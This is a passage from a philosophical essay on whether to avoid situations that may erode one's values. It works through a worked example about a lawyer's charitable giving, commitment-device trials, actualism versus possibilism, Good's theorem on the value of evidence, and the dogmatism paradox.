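People are likely to misjudge F by measuring it with their current values. Ana might promise that if she stops giving, she will write to everyone at the charity and confess. She would find that mortifying today, but after three years among lawyers who never think about the charity, she might find it only a bit awkward, or decline to write at all.

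Commenters on LessWrong discussed this problem while debating whether to avoid reading things that might change one's values. One said that most precommitments rely on consequences a person dislikes, so they fail if the person stops disliking those consequences. Another replied that people seldom change all their values at once, so they should base the precommitment on a value that will last. Money is a good candidate because it is useful for nearly any aim. Someone about to read such material could leave money with a trusted friend, who would give it to a charity promoting the threatened value if he judged that the person had abandoned that value.

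The sceptic answered that people sometimes change how much they care about money, and that the friend would struggle to detect a change of values in someone with an incentive to lie. The reply to the first objection was that money can be spent on whatever the new values favour. This is partly convincing, since someone whose enthusiasm shifts from helping the poor to opera will want money as much as before. But a partner in a law firm may not miss a sum that would have alarmed her as a trainee, so the penalty should grow with her income.

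The second complaint is much easier to meet if the condition is an action than if the friend has to judge what somebody cares about. A friend can check whether Ana has sent him a receipt for 15 by the end of December, though she might send it without any interest in the poor.

The friend's own values matter too, as Beck's remarks about the wife suggest. Another new recruit at the firm would be a poor choice, because he may come to think the arrangement was a youthful whim at about the same time Ana does.

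| Device | What keeps it working | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Her wish to look consistent | She finds a new audience or reinterprets the pledge |
| Automatic donation from salary | The effort of cancelling | She sends one email |
| Donor-advised fund | The money no longer belongs to her | It covers only what she has already paid in |
| Penalty held by a friend | Her wish for money, and the friend's loyalty | The sum is too small, or the friend changes too |

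A public pledge suits people whose friends will stay the same. If Ana's new friends think large donations are eccentric, her wish to look consistent may even work against the pledge. 80,000 Hours chose broad wording that let people revise their moral beliefs, but that wording also lets a corporate lawyer say sincerely that she is still improving the world effectively.

The effective altruist who counted his 38 acquaintances recommended donor-advised funds to people who hadn't yet decided where to give. The donor pays money into an account that a charity owns, and can later recommend which charities should receive it. The donor can't spend that money on a bigger house or a fancier wedding, as they could with savings. But the later self still makes the recommendations, so Ana's money for the poor could end up at an opera company. To prevent that, she would have to give it directly to an anti-poverty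 charity. He also suggested choosing training that leads mainly to altruistic work, such as a degree in development economics instead of economics, which would loosely restrict later career choices.

### What trials of commitment devices have found

Economists have tested several commitment devices on people trying to save money or change their habits. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered clients of a bank in the Philippines an account that restricted withdrawals until they reached a goal they had chosen. Of those offered the account, 28% opened one. After a year, bank savings in the group offered the account had risen by about 80% relative to a control group.

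Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020), another experiment in the Philippines, found that 55% of the low-income savers who took up a commitment product defaulted and lost money. Defaults were most common among people who knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so signed contracts they couldn't keep. In a trial in Malawi involving HIV testing, Derksen and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a substantial fraction of those who chose to risk a deposit lost it.

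Results for health are mixed. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) found that a commitment contract helped Filipino smokers quit, but few smokers wanted one. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) paid employees of a large American company to use its gym and then offered some of them a commitment contract. The combination raised attendance for several years, while payment alone had only a modest lasting effect. *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change* (2019), a systematic review, found an average extra weight loss of 1.5 kg across three trials with 409 participants. In most studies of commitment contracts, only 10% to 30% of people accept the offer.

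All these trials concern temptation. The saver who wants her money back on a bad day still wants to reach her goal, and the smoker still wants to quit. None of the trials was designed to test whether a commitment device binds someone who no longer wants the goal at all.

Some of the findings probably apply to lasting value change better than others. An account the client can't open will keep money from her as well when her values have changed as when she is tempted, because it doesn't depend on her motives. Penalties people choose for themselves look less dependable. John's savers set themselves tasks that proved too hard even though they presumably still wanted to save, and someone who expects her values to hold will probably choose too small a penalty as well. The low take-up is also a concern, because the people who most need a device may see no need for it.

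### Half of Ana's giving

Suppose that Ana joins the firm and locks in half of her later giving. Without a lock, a change of values after year three would leave 210 of good undone, so the lock saves 105 of it:

firm = 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × (90 + 105) = 120 + 117 = 237

The firm is now better than the charity by 37, and it would still be better if she locked in somewhat less than half of the giving. If she locks in a share s of the giving from year four onwards, the firm is worth 174 + 126s, which is more than the charity's 200 when s is above about 0.21. The firm can also be better even if the lock might fail. If she locks in half of the giving, and the lock has a chance q of holding if her values change, the firm is worth 174 + 63q, which is more than 200 when q is above about 41%.

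She has to find a way to commit money she hasn't yet earned. Schelling mentions that people may not sign away their future earnings, so she can't assign half of her donations from year four onwards to a charity. She could instead pay the 105 in advance by giving an extra 35 in each of her first three years. If her values survived, she could then give 15 a year instead of 30. This would be very secure but would mean living cheaply while her colleagues bought flats.

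Or she could leave 50 of her savings with a friend, who will give it to an anti-poverty charity if she ever fails to send a receipt for 15. This penalty is too small to change her behaviour, because at the start of year four a later Ana who cares only about money would rather lose 50 once than give away 105 over seven years. But the 50 would still reach the poor, so the firm would be worth 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × (90 + 50) = 204, slightly more than the charity. John's savers lost money when they defaulted and got nothing they wanted in exchange, but Ana can choose a penalty that is useful even if it fails to bind her.

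These sums include only donations. If Ana's values change, the lock will keep some of her money going to the poor, but she will vote, choose clients and advise younger lawyers according to her new values. If she cares about those things now, she should subtract something for them from the 237, whose margin of 37 is not large.

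## Staying away or staying and resisting

In her calculations, Ana assumes a 60% chance that she will stop giving if she joins the firm. That is an odd figure for her to use, because nobody at the firm will make her stop. If she stops in year four, it will be because she decided to. She seems to be treating her own conduct like the weather, as something to forecast and shelter from.

The philosopher Stephen White illustrates the complaint in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* with a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that savings or home repairs would be better. He says he is only predicting the gambling, not defending it, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He may well be right, but he is talking about his own decision as though it were someone else's.

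Part of his mistake doesn't carry over to Ana. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that, in Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Someone lying in bed and wondering whether to get up can't treat a high chance of staying there as a reason for either choice, because their decision can overturn the forecast. White points out that this applies only to the decision a person is making now. Ana is predicting what she will do with her salary three years after signing the contract, not whether she will sign it.

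### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave this problem its best-known form in 1986, adapting an example of Holly Smith's. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, even though nothing would prevent him from writing. The book would then get a very late review or none, which is the worst outcome. Should he accept?

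The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main answers. *Actualists* say he should decline, because of what would in fact happen if he accepted. *Possibilists* say he should accept and then write, because he should do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over his life.

Ana's possible futures rank in the same order. Joining the firm and giving for ten years is worth 300, choosing the charity is worth 200, and joining the firm but stopping her giving after year three is worth 90. If she would certainly stop, an actualist would tell her to choose the charity. A possibilist would tell her to join the firm and keep giving, since only her own later choices could prevent this.

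The obvious problem with possibilism is that someone who starts to follow it may bring about the worst outcome. Christopher Woodard's example is Smith, who is afraid of flying and would buy a plane ticket but not board the plane. It is hard to believe that she ought to buy the ticket, and a friend who knew her would surely tell her not to. The possibilist Fred Feldman replies that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This reply may explain what Smith's friend should say, but it doesn't help Ana much, because she is advising herself and can't follow advice she believes to be false.

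Possibilists have a better reply, which is that Smith ought to buy the ticket and board the plane, but *given that* she won't board, she ought not to buy it. Similarly, Ana ought to join the firm and keep giving, but if she isn't going to keep giving, she ought to choose the charity. This reply brings possibilism close to actualism in practice, and leaves open whether Ana may treat her own failure as settled when she decides.

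Actualism seems to let her do so too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty simply by being unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one person today, in which case he will stop there. Under actualism, he ought to kill one person today, even though he could kill nobody on either day.

Jackson and Pargetter accept that, on their version of actualism, Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, though he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would have had no obligation to decline. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their further claim that the right set of options depends on the question one is asking. So the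 answer to "Should I join?" is no, and the answer to "Should I join and keep giving?" is yes. Both answers may be correct, but Ana still needs to know whether to sign the one contract in front of her.

Possibilism has its own problem with people who could improve their values. Apathetic Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving to the poor. He could donate his spare income tomorrow either way, but he will do it only if he reads Singer tonight. Possibilism permits him to play video games, because playing tonight and donating tomorrow is among the best things he can do. Actualism requires him to read Singer. It would be strange to tell Andy that his choice tonight doesn't matter, and equally strange to say this to Ana about her choice of colleagues.

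A group of views called securitism takes a middle position. On these views, a future act is one of someone's options only if she can make sure now that she will do it. If Ana could make a resolution today that would keep her giving even in year ten, she should make it and join the firm. If no resolution she could make would last that long, she should plan around her later self as she would around another person. A resolute chooser and a sophisticated one would therefore get different advice.

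Jacob Ross worries that securitism excuses too much. He imagines Sally, a woman of impeccable character whom kidnappers will corrupt through no fault of her own. Nothing she intends now can prevent her from killing someone in five years, though she will be able to refrain when the time comes. Douglas Portmore's version of securitism implies that a plan in which she kills one person is permissible now, but it forbids the killing when the day arrives. Ross amends the theory so that it never permits the killing. On his view, Ana can plan around her later neglect of the poor without excusing it.

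Most of this debate assumes there is a fact about what Ana would do. *Probabilism* develops an alternative for people who think freedom requires an open future. Ana has only a probability to go on, and she already uses it when she compares 174 with 200. Jackson later defended a similar approach, in which a person should weigh each option by how likely she would be to act in different ways after choosing it.

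### Willing with a later self

Christine Korsgaard objects to such forecasts even when they are accurate. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she criticises Parfit's young Russian, who binds himself through his wife, for treating his middle-aged decision as a fact to work around instead of willing together with his later self. To commit himself to giving away the land, she thinks, he would have to act on a reason that he takes to hold for him at both ages.

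Korsgaard's complaint rests on her theory of action. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of the book, explains that on this theory a person acts only when the act is her own doing rather than the work of forces inside her. She must therefore act on a principle that represents her as a whole, much as a Canadian foreign minister who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks for Canada, while a pundit who demands the same speaks only for himself. On this view, the young Russian resembles a faction that uses its last months in office to bind the next government.

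According to the notice, people may not need to identify with a general principle to act. It cites Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't bring herself to sign the papers. Keeping the child is deeply her own act, though she acts on no principle. If that is right, the young Russian can act as himself without willing anything that covers his whole life.

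*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) also loosens the requirement. It holds that someone who commits herself to an act aims at unity with a later perspective, but needn't share a principle with the self who performs the act. This would hardly reassure the young Russian, who expects his later perspective to be that of a resentful landowner.

Korsgaard is right that something is missing from his plan. He arranges what will happen if his ideals fade but, as far as Parfit tells us, does nothing to keep them alive. He could, however, make those arrangements and also work to keep his ideals.

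### When a forecast becomes an excuse

White tries to say when you may rely on a prediction that you will behave badly. In his main example, it would be nice to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel if you do. An email would disappoint her but hurt her less.

The philosopher Berislav Marušić would call it "epistemic evasion" to use evidence to settle how you will speak to her, since that is for you to decide. White replies that you can admit a decision made now might not last through the call and still hold yourself responsible for whatever you say. Your unreliability is a defect in your agency, and ignoring the evidence would not remove it.

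Expecting to fail does not always justify giving up, either. White imagines Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in, he will probably walk out without confessing. He may still have good reason to go in, because confessing matters so much that even a small chance of doing it is worth taking.

But weighing everything by its probability can justify too much. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, while it can improve his standing with a popular crowd. By this reasoning, if he is going to betray her anyway, it is better that someone benefits. White thinks Pierre has turned his disloyalty into an opportunity, and that telling the secret to cheer somebody up would be no better.

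White proposes an anti-opportunism constraint to rule this out. Someone who expects to fail at the best course may choose the second best, but only for reasons she wouldn't have to set aside to take the best one. Sparing your mother's feelings is such a reason, because it also favours a kind phone call. Pierre can't appeal to his popularity, because a loyal friend would have given it up.

Ana's concern for the poor passes this test. It is her reason for preferring 200 at the charity to an unreliable 300 at the firm, and it would also be her reason for giving the 300 if she could rely on herself. Other attractions of the charity may not pass. Suppose that it did only 160 of good for the poor, but Ana valued its shorter hours at another 30. The charity would be worth 190 to her, more than the firm's 174. But if she trusted herself to keep giving, she would forgo the short hours for the sake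 of the 300, so under the constraint she can't count them now. Without them, the charity is worth 160 against the firm's 174, so she should join the firm and try to keep giving.

This result is demanding because it requires her to take the option she values less overall. It would be easier to accept if her expected failure were clearly a fault, like Pierre's disloyalty, but it is less clear whether a change in her values would be her fault.

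### A dinner and an amphitheatre

In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris argues that people should rely less on their characters and pay more attention to the situations they enter. He draws on experiments such as one that John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. They sent forty theology students to another building to give a talk, and on the way each student passed a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The students' religious outlook did little to predict who would stop.

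Doris imagines that your spouse is out of town and a colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner. If you trusted your character, you might go, sure that you would stay faithful. Doris advises you to decline, because you can't confidently predict from your present values what you will do after a few glasses of wine, and because it is much easier to say no on the phone that afternoon than to resist at dinner.

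The experiments don't quite prove that character is as weak as Doris thinks. They mostly measured how people treated strangers for a few minutes, and a student who hurried past a sick man might still be a reliable husband. But the advice only assumes that small circumstances can affect conduct more than people expect. Declining the invitation is also a decision, which answers part of the complaint about weather. Someone who declines out of loyalty to a spouse meets White's constraint, since the same loyalty would govern how she behaved at the dinner if she went.

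Augustine's *Confessions* describes how his friend Alypius trusted himself to resist a gladiatorial show and failed. Alypius was studying law in Rome and detested such shows. One day some fellow students dragged him to the amphitheatre. He told them that they could take his body there but couldn't fix his mind or his eyes on the show. He kept his eyes shut until a fighter fell and the crowd roared. Then he looked out of curiosity, confident that he would despise whatever he saw. Augustine writes that Alypius drank in the savagery along with the sight of the blood. He left wanting to come back, and later brought other people with him.

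Alypius regarded his conduct as his to decide, so his mistake can't have been treating it as a matter for prediction. He made a decision, and it failed at the first loud noise. Perhaps an earlier success had made him confident. In Carthage he had been obsessed with chariot races until a mocking remark in one of Augustine's classes made him give them up.

A possibilist needn't have advised Alypius to rely on his strength, though. Procrastinate and Ana face a dilemma because accepting and following through would be better than declining. For Alypius, sitting unmoved through the killing was no better than staying at home, unless he cared about winning the argument with his friends. If he could have got away from them, he should have gone home on every view. Actualists and possibilists give different advice only when the surroundings offer something worth having.

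Augustine is recalling one friend, and he tells the story to warn against relying on oneself instead of God, so it can't show how often confident people fail. But it does show how an act of weakness can lead to a change in values. Alypius opened his eyes against his wishes, or at least his plan, but by the time he went back he wanted to go.

### What people with good self-control do

Several studies suggest that people with good self-control are more likely to have stayed away from the show than to have sat through it. In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues collected 7,827 reports of current or recent desires from 205 adults, using devices that prompted them several times a day for a week. Trying to resist usually worked. People acted on about 17% of the desires they resisted, compared with about 70% of those they didn't. But people who scored high on a self-control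 questionnaire reported less conflict between their desires and their goals, so they had less to resist, and they didn't report more resistance than others.

That could mean they avoided temptation, or had weaker desires or better habits. Ent, Baumeister and Tice tested avoidance more directly in *Trait Self-Control and the Avoidance of Temptation* (2015). In one study, people with high self-control reported doing more to avoid temptation. In two others, they were more likely to choose to work in a place free of distractions than in a more appealing but distracting one.

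These studies compare people who already differ, so they can't show that avoidance causes success. Angela Duckworth and colleagues came closer to testing this in *A Stitch in Time* (2016), where they randomly assigned students to strategies for meeting their study goals. Students who changed their surroundings, such as by putting away a phone, reported meeting their goals better over the following week than those who tried to resist temptation directly. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht followed students for a semester in *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017). Students who experienced more temptation made less progress on their goals, while effortful resistance made no detectable difference.

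Most of these results rely on self-reports, and the randomised test lasted only a week. They still count against the idea that staying away is a strategy for people with weak self-control. The people in the restraint-bias research who trusted their self-control and sought out temptation seem to have misunderstood how self-control usually works.

But these studies, like the trials of commitment devices, all concern temptation, and none of the researchers tested whether avoidance protects people's values.

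### Resisting what one doesn't notice

Erosion is harder to resist than temptation because a person has to notice it as well as have the will to resist it. If a client offers Ana a bribe, she knows that there is something to refuse. There is no comparable moment when she starts to find poverty less upsetting, so she may not notice the change. She can refuse every bribe for three years and still lose her concern for the poor.

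How she keeps watch makes a large difference. Suppose that her concern falls by 3% a month, and that she can detect a difference only if it is larger than 5%. If she compares each month with the one before, she will never notice anything. After two years her concern will be at

0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48

of its original level, so she will have lost more than half of it. If she compares herself each month with how she felt when she started, she will notice in the second month, when the loss reaches about 6%. (Real concern doesn't come in percentages, but the difference between the two comparisons is real.) The Bay Area commenter noticed a change by remembering an earlier flare of frustration. Someone with a poor memory for her own feelings would need a written account, or a friend outside the firm who knew her before.

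Even if Ana notices the change, she has to recognise it as erosion and not as something she has learned, and she has to care about it. The later she notices, the less of her old concern is left to make her care. This is why Alypius's plan was worse than it looked. He had prepared to resist the show by force of will, but once he enjoyed it he no longer wanted to resist.

The complaint about weather also has less force here. Ana will decide whether to send money in year four, and she can't disown that decision, but she doesn't decide in the same way what she will care about by then. People don't choose to find inequality less upsetting, and they can't keep a feeling strong just by resolving to. So Ana may forecast her values much as she forecasts her health, and then infer what someone with those values would probably do. She is being evasive only if she ignores what she could do to change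 the forecast, such as seeing old friends or spending time with the people she wants to help.

White calls measures like these agency-supporting acts, because they make a person more likely to follow through. He asks how much someone should worry about what she would lose by taking such a measure and then failing anyway. Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps her nearly full pack of cigarettes, because she may well relapse and a new pack would cost $10. Her frugality shows that she isn't taking her attempt seriously, though it isn't opportunistic in the way Pierre's betrayal was. Keeping a crystal ashtray seems more innocent, since the ashtray won't tempt her. White suggests that people should perhaps discount such losses when the act supports their agency, but he isn't sure that this needs a separate rule, because the higher chance of quitting may already make it worth throwing the cigarettes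 away.

Ana would be reasoning like Patty if she joined the firm but didn't tell her friends about her plan to give, for fear of looking foolish if she stopped. The friends most likely to ask about her giving wouldn't know she had planned it. If she isn't willing to risk the embarrassment, she has some reason to doubt that she would resist at all, and more reason to choose the charity.

### What staying does for other people

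Ana has so far counted only the good her money would do, but someone who stays in a bad organisation might also improve it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a declining organisation and complaining from inside it. He pointed out that the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses the complaints that might have led to repairs. Gwillen's departure from Google could have harmed the remaining colleagues in this way.

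Staying doesn't guarantee influence. James Thomson worked on East Asia policy in the American government during the escalation of the Vietnam War and left in 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he described how the government domesticated its dissenters. Officials who opposed the bombing got a regular hearing, which let them feel they had done their duty and let their colleagues feel they had listened. President Johnson would greet one doubter as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson also described an effectiveness trap, in which officials kept quiet on one issue to have influence on a later one, then kept quiet on that one too.

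These officials may have kept their views throughout, so Thomson's account is more about silence than erosion. But an employee who stays to reform the organisation, and postpones every objection, is also exposed to its influence while she waits. If her values erode, she loses her motive for the reform she stayed to achieve. She may not notice, because she can keep telling herself that it isn't yet the right time to object.

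Ana can add reform to her sums. Suppose that she hopes to persuade the firm to open a free clinic for tenants, which would do 100 of good for the poor, and gives herself a 20% chance of success if she still cares about it. If she would need the full ten years, her values have to survive too:

firm = 174 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 182

The charity is still better at 200, and the clinic would have to do 325 of good for the firm to match it. If she could win the argument within her first three years, before her values are likely to change, the firm would be worth 174 + 0.2 × 100 = 194, and the clinic would have to do only 130 of good for the firm to match the charity.

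Ana should also ask what would happen without her. If another recruit would have pressed for the clinic anyway, Ana can't count all of its value as her own contribution. If nobody else in the office would raise the idea, she can count more of it, but she would also be surrounded by people who don't share her concern, so the 60% is more likely to be too low.

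## When avoidance shuts out good reasons

Ana's reasoning would work just as well for someone with terrible values. Martin gives money every year to a movement that wants to expel immigrants from his country. A hospital offers him a better-paid job on a ward where half the nurses are immigrants. He has noticed that members who take jobs like this drift out of the movement within a few years. They gradually stop wanting to expel immigrants because they eat lunch with them, not because anyone argues them out of it. If Martin's figures match Ana's, then by his present values the hospital job is worth 174 and his current job is worth 200, so he stays.

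Like the loan shark who refuses dinner with kind people, Martin is choosing well by his own standards, but he is also shutting out the experience most likely to show him that his aim is bad. Ana can't reply that only people with good values should use avoidance, because Martin thinks his values are good.

### What free evidence is worth

The objection is easiest to examine for beliefs, because decision theorists have a theorem about refusing to learn. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) describes two forerunners, Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

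Suppose that Ana has money for one of two health programmes. The established one does 60 of good whatever happens. The new one does 100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and she thinks the chance that it works is one half. If she chooses now, the new programme is worth 50, so she picks the established one and expects 60. Now suppose that someone offers her a free report that will settle whether the new programme works. Half the time she will learn that it does and get 100, and half the time she will learn that it doesn't and get 60:

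0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

The report is worth 20 to her. A report that is right only 80% of the time would still be worth reading. If it were favourable, the chance that the new programme works would rise to 0.8, making the programme worth 80. If it were unfavourable, she would go back to the established programme, which is worth 60. She therefore expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70, compared with 60 without the report. If the report were right only 55% of the time, even a favourable one would make the new programme worth only 55, so she would ignore it and get the same 60 as without it.

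Good proved that this holds in general. Let A_j be the acts open to her and e_k the possible results of looking. Then

max_j Σ_k P(e_k) × EU(A_j | e_k) ≤ Σ_k P(e_k) × max_j EU(A_j | e_k)

The left side is the value of choosing one act now and keeping it whatever the result, and the right side is the value of choosing the best act for each result. Reading free evidence can't lower Ana's expected payoff, but it can still harm her in a particular case. One time in ten, the 80% report will be favourable about a programme that doesn't work, and she will get nothing instead of 60.

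The proof needs several assumptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that looking must not alter what one is looking at, unlike Costello in an old comedy film, who makes sure a match is dry by lighting it. The person must also be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. That prisoner does better not to look. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, states a further assumption in his own version of the proof, that the person's basic desires stay the same. (Some doubts concern the theorem more generally. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, argue that it may be false, and that better advice would be to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.)

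Expected erosion breaks the assumption about desires. Suppose Ana can see the report only by working for a year at a consultancy whose staff care little about the poor. There is a chance r that she will come out caring only about herself and spend the money on a kitchen. By her present values, looking is now worth

80 × (1 − r)

which is less than 60 once r exceeds 25%. If r were 40%, looking would be worth 48, and she should choose in ignorance. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, reports a common view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem really involve a hidden cost of learning. Erosion fits that description. The cost comes from the year at the consultancy, though, and not from the report. If somebody posted her the report, she would have no reason to leave it unopened.

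The theorem applies to Martin if he refuses to read a pamphlet while admitting that he would weigh it soberly and want the same things afterwards. But he won't admit that, because he can describe every pamphlet from the other side as a worm in the brain. The theorem assumes that a person trusts his later self, so it doesn't apply to someone who doesn't.

Martin also can't defend his refusal by saying that he is certain. Someone who gives a claim zero probability and updates by Bayes's theorem will continue to give it zero probability whatever he reads, so pamphlets would be useless to him but harmless. If Martin deliberately avoids them, he must expect them to change him, either by giving him reasons or in some other way.

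Good's theorem assumes that what a person cares about for its own sake stays fixed, but a moral argument may change it. The theorem can still apply if she treats what matters as something she is uncertain about. If Ana gives some chance to the claim that animals matter as much as people, she can evaluate each act under both possibilities and count a good argument as evidence about which is true. The theorem then covers persuasion about values as well as facts, but it still does not cover erosion.

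### Resolving to ignore the other side

Martin might try a different defence. He isn't afraid of corruption, he could say, but he already knows that he is right. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument in 1972 that seems to support him. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) goes through it step by step:

1. A woman knows some claim, p.
2. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading, because it points towards something false.
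3. Once she draws the inference, she therefore knows that any evidence against p is misleading.
4. Someone who knows that a kind of action leads to a result she wants above all to avoid should resolve now not to take it.
5. Giving in to evidence against p would cost her a true belief, which she wants above all to avoid. So she should resolve now to ignore all such evidence.

This argument would allow anyone who knows something to ignore evidence against it, even though each step looks plausible. Gilbert Harman (not the Harman who wrote about being glad afterwards) replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once she hears a strong case against p, she may no longer know p, and so may no longer know that the case is misleading.

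That reply doesn't apply to a resolution she makes in advance, while she still has her knowledge. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, quotes an example from R. E. Fraser. Celia knows that her souvenir coin is fair. Walking home, she imagines it coming up heads a million times in a row, and resolves to stay confident that it is fair even if that happens.

A numerical example helps show where Celia goes wrong. Suppose she gives one chance in a million to the coin having two heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads, while a fair one lands heads n times running with probability 1/2ⁿ. After twenty heads, the odds between the two are about even. After thirty, they are about a thousand to one that the coin has two heads. Before the first toss, Celia can be nearly certain that *either* she won't see thirty heads in a row *or* the coin is fair. But she is certain of this because she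 doesn't expect thirty heads. If they come up, the statement is true only if the coin is fair, which is almost surely false by her own original probabilities. The philosopher Roy Sorensen called this junk knowledge, since a person can't use it when the occasion arrives.

Simpson rejects step 3 for a related reason. Elena knows from her teacher that there is an exam tomorrow. She also realises that if a trustworthy friend told her it was off, she couldn't reasonably dismiss the news based on what she knows now. So ordinary knowledge of p doesn't put her in a position to know that all evidence against p is misleading.

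Philosophers disagree about whether a resolution to ignore evidence is ever justified. Baumann, in *Knowledge and Dogmatism*, holds that knowledge never entitles anyone to ignore evidence. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends ignoring evidence against what one really knows, if one cares above all about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones, and cites Kripke's own remark that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational. It also distinguishes what a person should do given all the facts from what she should do given what she can tell. In the first sense, a gravely ill woman should drink the cure in front of her even if she has no idea what is in the cup. The distinction matters for Martin because, although someone who knows p should perhaps stop listening, people who only think they know p can't tell that they don't know it.

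Simpson allows some exceptions too. He has resolved to ignore any evidence that black people are inherently criminal, because he believes he knows it would be misleading. Martin would say the same about evidence in favour of his immigrant colleagues. Another of Simpson's examples suggests a difference. Someone who has studied the climate models, read the reports and looked into rival explanations can dismiss the flimsy testimony of some oil executives. She can do so because she has already examined the question closely and their testimony is weak compared with the evidence she has. Martin hasn't done anything comparable, since he has never shared a lunch table with an immigrant and wants to avoid doing so.

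### When to defer to a foreseen opinion

If Martin can't say that he knows, he needs grounds for distrusting his later self. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational person must not distrust it. His principle, which he called Reflection, is

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

In words, supposing that she will later give A a probability of r, she should give it r now. Skyrms uses a condition of the same form for a narrower purpose. In his account, a person who meets it regards a coming change of belief as learning, and Good's theorem then holds however the change comes about.

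One consequence is that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to have later. A person can expect evidence to change her opinion, but she should not be able to predict the direction. Suppose Martin is 95% sure that his immigrant neighbours are hostile to him, and is certain that a year on the ward would bring this down to 30%. If he thinks the year would teach him something, he should be at 30% already, so by staying at 95% he is treating the year as something other than learning.

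He may be entitled to do that. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it can predict that in an hour she will be almost sure she can fly, but she would be foolish to believe it now. William Talbott gave an example without drugs, in which a man eating spaghetti this evening knows that in a year he won't remember the meal and will think it unlikely that he ate spaghetti on this date. His later doubt gives him no reason to doubt what he is eating now, because even though his reasoning will be sound, he will have lost the evidence he has tonight.

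Van Fraassen defended Reflection by comparing stating an opinion to making a promise, since it sounds odd to promise something and add that one probably won't do it. He also argued that a clever bookmaker could sell anyone who violates Reflection a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Christensen answered that a bookmaker could do the same to a married couple who disagree, and nobody concludes that either of them is irrational. Most philosophers now accept some restriction on Reflection. A person should defer to her later opinion if she expects to reach it by reasoning well from good evidence, without forgetting what she knows now.

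Ana may worry about something like Talbott's case as well as LSQ. If her concern for the poor rests on having lived among them, three years in an office tower may weaken her memories of that life and leave her later self with less to base her judgment on.

Under the restriction, Martin also needs evidence that the ward corrupts people's judgement. If his only evidence is that those who work there come to disagree with him, he is assuming what he needs to show. With LSQ, enough other users have jumped off roofs to show that the drug impairs judgement, so nobody has to settle first whether this particular user can fly. Gwillen could look for similar evidence by checking whether people at rival companies grow just as loyal to their own employers.

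His suspicion has some basis, though, because some of the warmth he would feel after a year might be mere habit. But he would also find out whether the nurses were hostile to him, how they treated patients and what they wanted for their children. He could discount the warmth and still have learned all of that.

### Sympathy against principle

In some cases the person who changes can't state what he has learned. Jonathan Bennett's essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) is about the boy in Mark Twain's novel, who grew up among slaveholders in Missouri. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they get closer to free territory, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because he believes he is helping to steal the property of a woman who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, and Jim calls after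 him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Two men hunting runaways stop the canoe and ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tells them the man is white, and afterwards despises himself for his weakness.

Bennett stresses that Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong. All his principles support Miss Watson, and he can't think of an argument for Jim's side. His sympathy overrides them, and he decides that since he can't manage to do right, he will stop bothering about it. Sharing food, night watches and danger with Jim had made him a worse defender of slave property without giving him any reason he recognised, so by the definition of erosion, life on the raft was eroding his values. If Huck had planned by his principles and foreseen how the journey would affect him, he would have got off the raft.

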